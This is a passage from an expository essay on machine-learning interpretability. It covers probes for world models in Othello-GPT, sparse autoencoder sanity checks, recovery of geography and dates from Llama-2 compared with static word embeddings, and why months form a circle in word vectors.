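Garg applied this to earlier work on whether language models represent the truth of a statement. Some of the test statements compared two numbers. A classifier that only counted words and short letter sequences judged 97–99% of these correctly, so a probe's success on them is little evidence that the model represents truth. But researchers had also trained probes on the number comparisons and tested them on claims about Spanish translations. Those probes were right 97% of the time, while the text classifier fell to chance, so the wording of the statements can't explain the probes' accuracy.

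Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status fared worse. They had scored 94–98%, but a text classifier scored 92–98% on the same conversations, which were role-plays written to reveal these attributes. As Garg says, such scores can't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

When the data change, a probe's score should be compared with its ceiling, because both can fall together. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several medical-style studies, where the right weights depend on a hidden variable, which is how much the true effects differ between studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the hidden variable. The share of the gap that the probe covered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%,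 so the lower R² doesn't show that the representation deteriorated.

### Learned, emergent and causal

Li and colleagues turn these concerns into criteria. As before, hidden causes z produce the data x = g(z). The first part of the network computes activations h = f₁(x), and the rest computes the output y = f₂(h). Let φ(z) be a simplified description of the world, such as the robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and let p be a probe.

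| Term | Condition | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | p(h) = φ(z) | A simple function of the activations gives its position |
| Learned | No equally simple q has q(x) = p(h) | The pixels don't give the position as easily |
| Emergent | No equally simple r has r(y) = p(h) | The motor commands don't give it away |
| Causal | a(y) = ψ(p(h)) for some aspect a of the output and some function ψ | Changing the represented position changes where the robot steers, as predicted |

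In practice, these equations only need to hold approximately. Both p and φ have to be simple. Otherwise the definition would cover every network, because we could choose any p and call its output a model of the world. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues accept a φ that people can readily judge, such as whether a review sounds happy.

The emergence condition excludes cases where the training task requires the network to represent the property. For example, a network trained to output the mood of a review would be expected to represent mood in its later layers. Li and colleagues contrast this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers could make the network write positive or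 negative text by fixing that neuron at different values.

That experiment also meets the causal condition, which is needed because a probe might read a variable from activations that later layers ignore. The neuron controls only the tone of the text, not the next character. A complete causal model would determine the whole output, so that y = ψ(p(h)). Li and colleagues think such a model is unlikely ever to be found for a system like ChatGPT, but possible for small networks such as those that do modular addition.

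The learned condition is hard to test because x and h can contain very different numbers of values, and a weighted sum of 12,000 values has more weights to adjust than a weighted sum of 500. One remedy is to pass x through a random function that returns as many values as h, then fit the same kind of probe to the result. An untrained copy of the network can serve as the random function.

### A model that was in the data all along

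Data can contain a hidden model of the world. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems whose state consists of n numbers and changes by a fixed smooth rule. Takens proved that if someone records only one quantity from such a system at regular intervals, then, under mild conditions, windows of 2n + 1 successive measurements trace out a smoothly deformed copy of the system's full dynamics.

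A pendulum making small swings shows how this can happen. Its state has two parts, position and velocity, and we record only the position u at each time step. The position follows a cosine wave with some frequency ω, so by the formula for the cosine of a difference, the velocity is

v_t = ω · (u_t cos ω − u_{t−1}) / sin ω

as long as sin ω isn't zero. The unrecorded velocity is a weighted sum of the last two recorded positions. A linear probe would find it in a network that did nothing except pass on its inputs.

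A network trained to predict a system's next measurement may turn out to contain a neat copy of the whole system. The network didn't necessarily discover this copy, because it could have been in the input from the start. Li and colleagues raise the same worry about the maps that researchers have found in language models.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

Board games avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know the exact state of the game at every moment. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have changed many times.

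Their network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer with 512 activations per layer for each move. Its input was a list of moves in which each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary symbol. It was given no information that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colours or that discs could flip. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was then illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memory can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

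They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others had a hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 110,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

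Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so a probe seems to do quite well even on an untrained network. This is because random weights still pass on information about which moves the players made, and whether a square is occupied is a simple function of the move list. The important comparison is between the trained and untrained networks, because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might have worked out the board itself. If it had, it should have been able to do so from the untrained network too.

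### Mine and yours

The linear probes had barely improved with training, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. They relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy in the same network, compared with 75% for black and white.

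The difference comes down to a product. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then the disc is black when

s · t = +1

and white when s · t = −1. No weighted sum of s and t can reproduce their product, just as no weighted sum of two coin tosses could. The nonlinear probe must have been doing the multiplication itself. The network had no reason to do it, because the rules treat both colours alike and legality depends only on whose discs are whose. People had designed the original probe around the colours they see on the board, and so they nearly missed a simpler description that the network had found.

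*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* confirmed the result separately, and found that the linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. They report that they could link the models' internals to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the board features were very similar across the models.

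In the 2023 experiments, the linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%, less than always guessing "empty" would, so beating that baseline proves little. Garg provides a much tougher baseline, a program that records who placed a disc on each square and when, but never flips any. It gets 81% of the squares right for "mine", "yours" and "empty". The linear probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the remaining gap, which only the effect of the flips could fill. For black and white, the linear probe scored 74%, below the baseline of 80%. By this test, the "mine" and "yours" board counts as learned under the 2025 criteria.

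The network's representation of the Othello board is probably emergent too. In random games, an ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move none. Many discs could change colour without affecting which moves are legal, so you can't work out the whole board from the output.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered it partway through the computation. They ran the network on the start of a game, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one chosen disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the N moves the network rated most probable, and counted every wrong or missing move.

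Over 1,000 cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, which used edited boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Training had included no such positions, yet the network's predictions followed the rules on the edited board.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They took the direction d that their probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added a multiple of it to the activations in each layer:

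h ← h + αd

This brought the errors down from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

These tests are far stricter than Zhang's test of the Breakout network. Zhang also moved activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more. But the experiment measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Pushing a network's activations further from their normal values will usually disturb its predictions more, whatever the direction represents.

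### Rules of thumb

Othello-GPT must do more than work out the board and then use it to find the legal moves, although *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises earlier research as supporting this two-step account. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer from which they could read the complete board, and the first from which they could read all the legal moves. From about move 30, the midpoint of the game, they could sometimes read the moves at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end.

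They suggest this is because the network also has shortcuts. Late in the game, an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a crude rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. The network still uses its internal board in late positions, since edits to it still worked there, with an average of 0.11 errors. It appears to combine the board with other methods. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the network uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", and say that its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

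Passes may be one place where a shortcut fails. A player with no legal move must pass, and the move list doesn't show it. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% after a pass, so errors were more than 20 times as frequent. Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads that pick out one player's moves by attending to every second move, a rule that fails once someone passes. These heads are a plausible cause of the errors, but nobody has shown that they are responsible.

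Othello-GPT is the best case we have of a network discovering a latent variable that was absent from its data. Its representation of the board is learned, emergent and causal, and researchers have either tested each property or can argue for it from the rules of the game. But the case also shows that a high probe score is little evidence about the rest of the network's computation.

### Looking without a target

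A probe can only find what someone thinks of looking for, and the "mine" and "yours" encoding very nearly escaped notice for that reason. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list a network's features without choosing a target. They rest on the idea that a network represents more features than it has activations, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder tries to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

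h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The directions d are the same for every input, while the amounts z come from a layer like those in an ordinary network and can't be negative. Training minimises

|h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

As with the methylation clock, the penalty makes most of the z's exactly zero. Researchers then look at the texts for which a given z is large and try to name what those texts have in common. In early work on small language models, researchers found units for DNA sequences and legal terminology. These are only candidate features, because nothing in the training requires the network itself to use them.

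In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds the right directions when those directions are known in advance. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up, on average, 20 out of 3,200 random directions. When all the directions were equally common, which was the easiest version of the test, three of four leading kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three found only 3. The fourth kind, which allows only a fixed number of nonzero z's for each input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, the fourth kind found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

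An autoencoder can thus describe activations fairly well in terms unrelated to how the activations arose. All four kinds were given the same data, so the success of the fourth also shows how much the results depend on inductive bias.

### Random weights and random directions

No one has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Comparisons with random networks show how informative those tests are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can interpret transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is possible because text is full of patterns and a random network still passes on which words it received, so a unit that responds to legal terms may reflect only their presence in the input.

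Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 directions. One control fixed the directions at random values. Another fixed the weights that determine when each unit responds. A third, the "soft-frozen" control, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

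The soft-frozen control did about as well as full training. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for full training. In the interpretability test, one language model described each unit and another used the description to guess which texts would activate it. The guesses were right 88% of the time for the control and 90% for full training. The control also matched or beat full training at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying its people speak French.

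However, this control is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 · (random part) + 0.6 · (learned part)

where the two parts are at right angles. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 to something meaningful is therefore a great deal of learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6.

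The fully frozen controls still did well on one common test, which looks for the single unit that best identifies a concept such as the topic of a news story. In one comparison, random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Among over 70,000 units, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and that seems right. A list of units with plausible names is weak evidence that a network has discovered those concepts. Interventions are better evidence, but only if they clearly outperform the same interventions with random directions.

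### One concept, one direction?

Much of the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in its activations, each standing for one concept that a person could name. If so, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. The hypothesis could easily be wrong, though there is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many variables, such as the state of an Othello board, as directions.

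A longer list isn't necessarily better. Suppose a network represents ten colours and ten shapes with 20 directions. An autoencoder with enough spare units might give each of the 100 combinations its own unit, which would hide the simpler scheme the network uses. Knowing that a unit responds to French text also doesn't tell us how the network recognises French or what it does with that information.

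A network's behavior can also reflect knowledge that the network doesn't represent anywhere. The modular addition network gives the same answer for a + b as for b + a, but no direction in its activations represents the fact that order doesn't matter. The answers match because of how the network combines the two numbers. Its circles also fit the strong hypothesis poorly, since a position on a circle takes two coordinates and neither means much by itself.

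### Motion in video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues probed every layer of several large video models for physical variables. The models included Meta's V-JEPA 2 family, which learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a video. The researchers generated 392 short videos of a rolling ball, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. They also used existing pairs of videos in which the second breaks a law of physics, for example when an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone.

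Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers. This is weak evidence that speed counts as learned, because a faster ball changes more of the picture between frames, and a fairly simple function of the pixels might reveal that. Probes could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, the accuracy of probes for telling possible from impossible videos rose from near chance to 85–95%. From that point on, a probe for direction trained on one half of the picture also began to work on the other half. The early layers contained signs of motion tied to particular places, while the later ones represented direction independently of the ball's position.

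Inside the network, direction forms a ring, with different neurons responding most strongly to different angles. But the ring alone did not control the decoded angle. To move that angle to a chosen target, the researchers had to shift the activations along dozens of separate directions in activation space at once, and shifting along only one left an error of more than 80 degrees. This fits poorly with the strong feature hypothesis and with the idea that the model contains a compact physics engine, with one set of variables for every purpose. The activations used to read direction overlapped with those used to spot impossible events no more than random sets of the same size would.

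Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between patches that were close together in space and time, in the layers where direction appears. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while recognition of objects in still photographs hardly changed. This is good evidence that those layers compute something specific to motion. The steering experiment shows less, because the researchers judged its success by what their probes decoded. Unlike with the edits to Othello-GPT, we can't tell whether the model would have predicted a different future for the ball.

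## Did language models find the structure of the world, or was it already in the text?

Othello-GPT learned from records of games on a 64-square board, whereas language models learn from text about the real world. Researchers have probed language models for information about where places are and when people lived.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained to predict the next token of a text. They collected the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, and of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through the models and recorded the activations at its last token. They fitted linear probes to these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a person's year of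 death. They did the same for four other sets of names. The table gives R² on names that were not used to fit the probes.

| Names | Variable | Smallest model (7 billion parameters) | Largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
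| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information was already in a form that a weighted sum could recover. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model". They distinguished this from a full causal model, which would also represent how the world changes.

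They also raised an objection to their own result. Llama-2 might only have a separate direction for each country, active for places in that country. A probe could multiply each direction by the country's average latitude and add up the results. It would put every French town in the middle of France and still score well, but the geometry would come from the probe's training answers, not from the network.

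To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of all predicted positions that were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own spatial coordinates, because directions in its activations that represent larger or smaller regions could have the same effect.

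Their remaining evidence comes from individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. When they fixed one such "time neuron" at different values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, the model became much worse at predicting the word "Europe" at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna.

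The finding extends beyond Llama-2 and trained probes. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others that return one vector for a whole text. They chose a few early and a few late texts, subtracted the early vectors from the late ones and added up the differences to get an axis. They then ranked other texts by how closely their vectors aligned with it. They report that this put State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. But speeches from the same period mention the same wars and politicians, so a much simpler record of which words appear together might also put them in order.

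### The same probes on fixed word vectors

A static word embedding is such a record. It gives each word one vector, computed from the words that occur near it, and the vector stays the same in every sentence. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the tests on places and historical figures with static vectors instead of Llama-2's activations, using the same names, the same split between training and test data, and the same kind of probe. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so "Caspian Sea" was halfway between "Caspian" and "Sea".

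Across three widely used static embeddings, R² was 0.50–0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84 for the Llama-2 models. The static embeddings did considerably worse, but they explained about half the variance without a network processing the name. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that earlier studies had recovered geography from word counts, but only for a few hundred cities and with fairly weak correlations. They had not tried static embeddings on their own, much larger data set.

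Barenholtz also looked for the words that let a probe distinguish east from west. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. The names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". The similarity of a place's name to some of these words correlates with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words gives a coordinate.

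The same control weakens some claims about inner states. Anthropic researchers found directions for emotions in their model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. Those stories were not public, so Barenholtz used similar ones about twelve emotions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41–51% of them, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about grief shares many words with other stories about grief, even if the word "grief" never appears.

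### Countries or coordinates?

The language models' higher scores could come from locating places more precisely or just from sorting them into countries more accurately. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The same method applied to centuries gives 1.00 for year of death. So Barenholtz also measured how well each probe ordered places within their country and people within their century, where such a predictor scores zero.

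| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static vectors) | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from picking the right country or century. Richer word associations would also help with that, because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions.

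For dates, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 0.4% of the variance in year of death lies within centuries, because the data span almost 3,000 years. Suppose a model had a genuine timeline, but with every date blurred by about the same amount. The correlation within centuries would then be roughly

r = √(0.004 / (0.004 + (1 − R²)/R²))

For the three values of R² in the table, this gives 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12, almost exactly what Barenholtz measured. Llama-2's median error was 95 years, which is too imprecise to put people from the same century in order. The results fit an imprecise timeline as well as they fit a crude sorting by century.

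For places, the calculation supports Barenholtz. About 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% of the variance in longitude lies within countries, so an evenly blurred map as accurate as Llama-2's would give within-country correlations of about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The measured correlations were 0.35 and 0.23. However, when Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's activations that could be predicted from a place's country and fitted a new probe to the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2's activations evidently contain more information about positions within countries than a single worldwide probe uses.

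Leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data was a harder test, and every representation failed it. A probe trained on Llama-2's activations without any places in the Americas misplaced them by about 150 degrees of longitude. When Barenholtz left out blocks of years instead, the R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and −0.11 for GloVe, which is slightly worse than always guessing the average.

Part of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. The average of the vectors for "George" and "Washington" doesn't identify the president. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. For the places and people it covers, these vectors closed most of the gap:

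| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia less closely than it appears from R², which depends heavily on the largest errors. Pythia's typical error was only half as large as theirs. The comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already linked to the right place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, as do the lists of places. Still, the article vectors show that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's success once it is clear which place or person a name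 refers to.

### What the control leaves open

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding can't show whether language models have internal models of the world. He does not claim that they lack them. The largest model in the reanalysis had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may contain finer maps. The control also doesn't test causal and behavioural findings, because a list of fixed vectors has no output to change. So it doesn't undermine Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on neurons or the edits to Othello-GPT's board.

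Some causal evidence is weaker. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a later Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for relations such as "above" and "left". They then added these directions to the activations to test whether the output shifted towards the chosen relation, and they report that the model uses them. But they judged success by matching words in the output, so a direction that only made the word "left" more likely would pass this test without representing space.

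They also checked whether the direction for "diagonally above and right" was the sum of those for "above" and "right". After they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the angle between the diagonal direction and the sum was only 6 degrees on average. In the full activations it was 67 degrees, so the additive geometry describes only a small part of what the model represents about these sentences.

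Barenholtz suggests testing models on items whose described location or date conflicts with the one implied by their names and the words that usually appear near them. A model that tracks place and time should follow the description, whereas one that relies on associations should get the answer wrong.

### Why the months fall on a circle

It may seem surprising that counting neighbouring words can produce anything like a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how it happens. Let P_ij be how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j how often each occurs overall. By chance, the two would occur together at a rate of P_iP_j. Karkada and colleagues compare the actual rate with this one:

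M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

M_ij is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that tend to occur together. Static embeddings such as Word2Vec approximately choose the word vectors so that the dot product of vectors i and j comes as close as possible to M_ij. The best vectors come from the main components of the table M, which are patterns φ that M only rescales:

Mφ = μφ

Word i then has the coordinate φ_i√μ on that component, and the components with the largest μ matter most.

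In the part of the table that covers the twelve months, suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, with December and January counted as neighbours. January and March then have the same entry as August and October, and each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

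Number the months m = 0 to 11 and write C(d) for the entry of two months that are d months apart. Consider a wave that completes k cycles in a year, cos(30°km). Multiplying it by row m of the table means adding up its values at all twelve months, each weighted by C. The months d places before and after m have the same weight, and together they contribute

C(d) · [cos(30°k(m + d)) + cos(30°k(m − d))] = 2C(d) cos(30°kd) · cos(30°km)

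This is the original wave at month m, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on m. Adding up all the pairs, month m itself and the month opposite it in the year gives μ_k · cos(30°km), where

μ_k = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°k) + C(2) cos(60°k) + … + C(5) cos(150°k)] + C(6) cos(180°k)

The same calculation works for sines. Whatever the values of C, the components are therefore sines and cosines, and C only determines how large each one is. For illustration, let C start at 1 and halve with every month of separation:

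| Cycles per year, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, μ_k | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The component with k = 0 is the same for every month, so it can't separate them. The largest of the others is the pair with one cycle per year, which gives month m the coordinates

0.575 · (cos 30°m, sin 30°m)

January is at 0 degrees, April at 90, July at 180 and October at 270, so the months form a circle in calendar order. The pair with two cycles per year is weaker and puts January and July in the same place. In three dimensions, it bends the circle into a saddle.

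The same kind of symmetry produces the circles in the networks that learned modular addition, and the addition table has it exactly. Text might not have it at all, so Karkada and colleagues checked the English Wikipedia. They found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The months formed a circle in static vectors computed from these counts and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

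"May" was out of place in the static vectors because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma when the input was the word alone, but it moved into position when it followed "The month of the year is". Unlike a fixed vector, a language model can use context in this way.

Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, again made up of waves, instead of a closed loop. The curve has kinks at the two World Wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them that the symmetry breaks down. For the 48 contiguous American states, the main components vary slowly across the map, much as they would if distance alone determined how often two states are mentioned together.

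The theory also explains why linear probes work. A sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line over a limited range, and latitude increases steadily from south to north, as such a line does. Each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. Outside the range used for fitting, the same sum can be badly wrong, which may be one reason the probes failed on continents they were not fitted on.

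### Removing the direct evidence

A sceptic could reply that the vectors merely copy the table, since the rates at which pairs of months occur together already have the pattern of a circle. Karkada and colleagues therefore removed that evidence. They set the rate for every pair of months to what chance would produce, as if they had deleted every sentence in which two months appear together. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when drawing it.)

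This depended on compression. Their vocabulary had 25,000 words, and vectors with 25,000 numbers each could have reproduced the blanked entries. Vectors with only 1,000 numbers have to capture patterns that many words share, such as the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August", so December and January end up with similar vectors even if no sentence mentions both.

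To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a latent variable. Each word i has a favourite time, t_i, and occurs at time t with probability

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) · g(u + Δ) over the year. How often two words occur together therefore depends only on how far apart their seasons are, and the table for all seasonal words is circulant, not just the part for the months. The μ of each wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Blanking the months changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however many other words there are, so with enough seasonal words the effect becomes negligible.

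Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation with much smaller tables. They recovered the circle using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, even after blanking the entries for pairs of months. Adding more seasonal words made the reconstruction more accurate. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order, because numbers aren't tied to seasons.

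### Whose structure is it?

These results undermine one argument for deep networks. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted superficial statistics with coherent representations of the world, but word counts are superficial statistics, and they yield a rough map, a timeline and a calendar. Finding these in a language model doesn't by itself show that its many layers did anything remarkable.

Static vectors are still learned, because they come from fitting numbers to a large body of text. Before that fitting, each word is an arbitrary symbol, and the symbols for "December" and "January" don't show that the two months are neighbours. If a variable counts as discovered only when a simple function can't read it from the input, then the input to test is those symbols rather than the static vectors. The static vectors show that a shallow method can do much of the learning.

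People wrote the text, but nobody arranged it as a map. People have also published maps and coordinates, but Karkada and colleagues deleted every number with a decimal point from their text, including any coordinates in that form, and the geography of the American states still appeared. Similarly, nobody gave "ski" a position on a circle. The articles were about holidays, sport and storms, and the fitting procedure combined millions of such remarks into one consistent arrangement.

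The text has this structure because the world does. Snow falls in winter, so people ski then and mention skiing together with winter months. Neighbouring towns share roads, rivers and wars, so people write about them together. In x = g(z), the seasons and the positions of towns are part of z, and the writers are part of g, like the lens and electronics of a camera.

However, writers distort the world they describe. The kinks in the timeline show which years Wikipedia's authors write about most. British spelling helps identify eastern places because of where British English spread historically, so it is only indirectly related to longitude. Llama-2 probably scores poorly on New York City because few people write about most of its schools and bridges.

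Text also reflects what its writers had in mind, whether or not it was real. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study in which Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found that the language of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Recovering a map from text therefore shows that the writers described places consistently. The map's accuracy depends on whether the real world constrained what they wrote, and a system trained only on that text cannot independently check this.

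This is partly true of people as well. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that human knowledge goes far beyond personal experience largely because of language. Most people who know that Mongolia lies north of China have never been to either country, though they could go there and check.

### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, base a general account of large models on the human origin of their data. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and they argue that it is a mistake to view the models mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

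The comparison with markets is the most useful here. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises a great many facts about production that no buyer needs to know. A manufacturer can learn from a rising price that copper has become scarce without learning which mine has closed. The price leaves out most of the detail, but it depends on real events and contains information that no individual trader had. The map in Llama-2 is a similar summary of what a very large number of people wrote.

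The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the co-authors, describes language models in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) as ways of interpolating, extrapolating, smoothing and sampling from the text and pictures that people have put online. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual, and intellect, the habits, symbols and conventions that a society stores and hands down. Shalizi argues that models provide stored intellect because they have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of human writing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* restates the group's position that it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

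This view leaves plenty of room for discovery, though it is often taken as the sceptical side of the dispute. Farrell and colleagues say that models are surprisingly good at abstracting subtle patterns and could find some that are "invisible to any particular human". A pattern spread across thousands of books may be a fact about the world that none of their authors noticed. Shalizi is more doubtful. He thinks markets and scientific disciplines achieve things that no individual mind could, but is not sure that cultural traditions do. In 2025 he said that if large models do, he had no idea what those things might be.

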